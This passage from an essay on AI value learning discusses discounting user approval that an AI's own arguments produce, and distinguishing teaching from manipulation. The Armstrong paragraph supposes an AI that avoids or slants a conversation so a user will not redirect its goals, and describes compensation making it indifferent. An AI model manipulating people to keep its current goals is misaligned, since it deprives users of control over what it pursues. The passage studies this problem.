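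Mira and Tomas could each do better by asking the AI to discount any approval that develops while it is arguing for the change, and to respect approval that develops without its help. Tomas's change of mind would then count, because it came from living with his daughters. For Mira, the AI could look at similar people. Suppose 5% of them come to favor the simulation within a year when no AI argues for it, and 60% do when an AI argues for it. If 5% of the second group would have changed their minds anyway, then 55 of every 60 approvals in that group depend on the AI's arguments.

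That figure does not prove manipulation, because the AI may simply have been a good teacher. Most people who learn calculus wouldn't have done so without instruction. A waiting period would help distinguish teaching from manipulation. If Mira still favored the simulation after a year without talking to the AI, her approval would deserve more weight, because most of the AI's influence faded quickly in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. But some effects of manipulation last, and people forget much of what they learn.

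An AI that keeps learning someone's values may also try to control what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, explains that such agents face a conflict between following their current values and learning new ones. Suppose an AI is building simulations and expects Mira to ask it to plant forests instead. If continuing scores 10 under its current values and switching scores 4, it has a reason to avoid or slant that conversation. Armstrong presents an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive. One way to make an agent indifferent is to compensate it, here with 6 extra points if Mira asks for forests, so that it expects 10 whatever she says. This removes the AI's reason to manipulate her but gives it no reason to protect her from manipulation by others.

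Someone may have manipulated Mira into distrusting herself. Cults sometimes teach their members that any future doubt will be a sign of outside corruption. A member who tells an AI, "If I come to approve of leaving, assume I was manipulated," is making the same request as Mira. If the AI always honored such requests, it would help the cult keep its members, but refusing them all would leave Mira unprotected. The synthesis could take into account the member's other preferences, such as a wish not to be lied to or a habit of wanting to hear both sides, and whether the distrust arose before the cult's teaching. Someone who grew up in the cult may have no preferences from before the teaching began.
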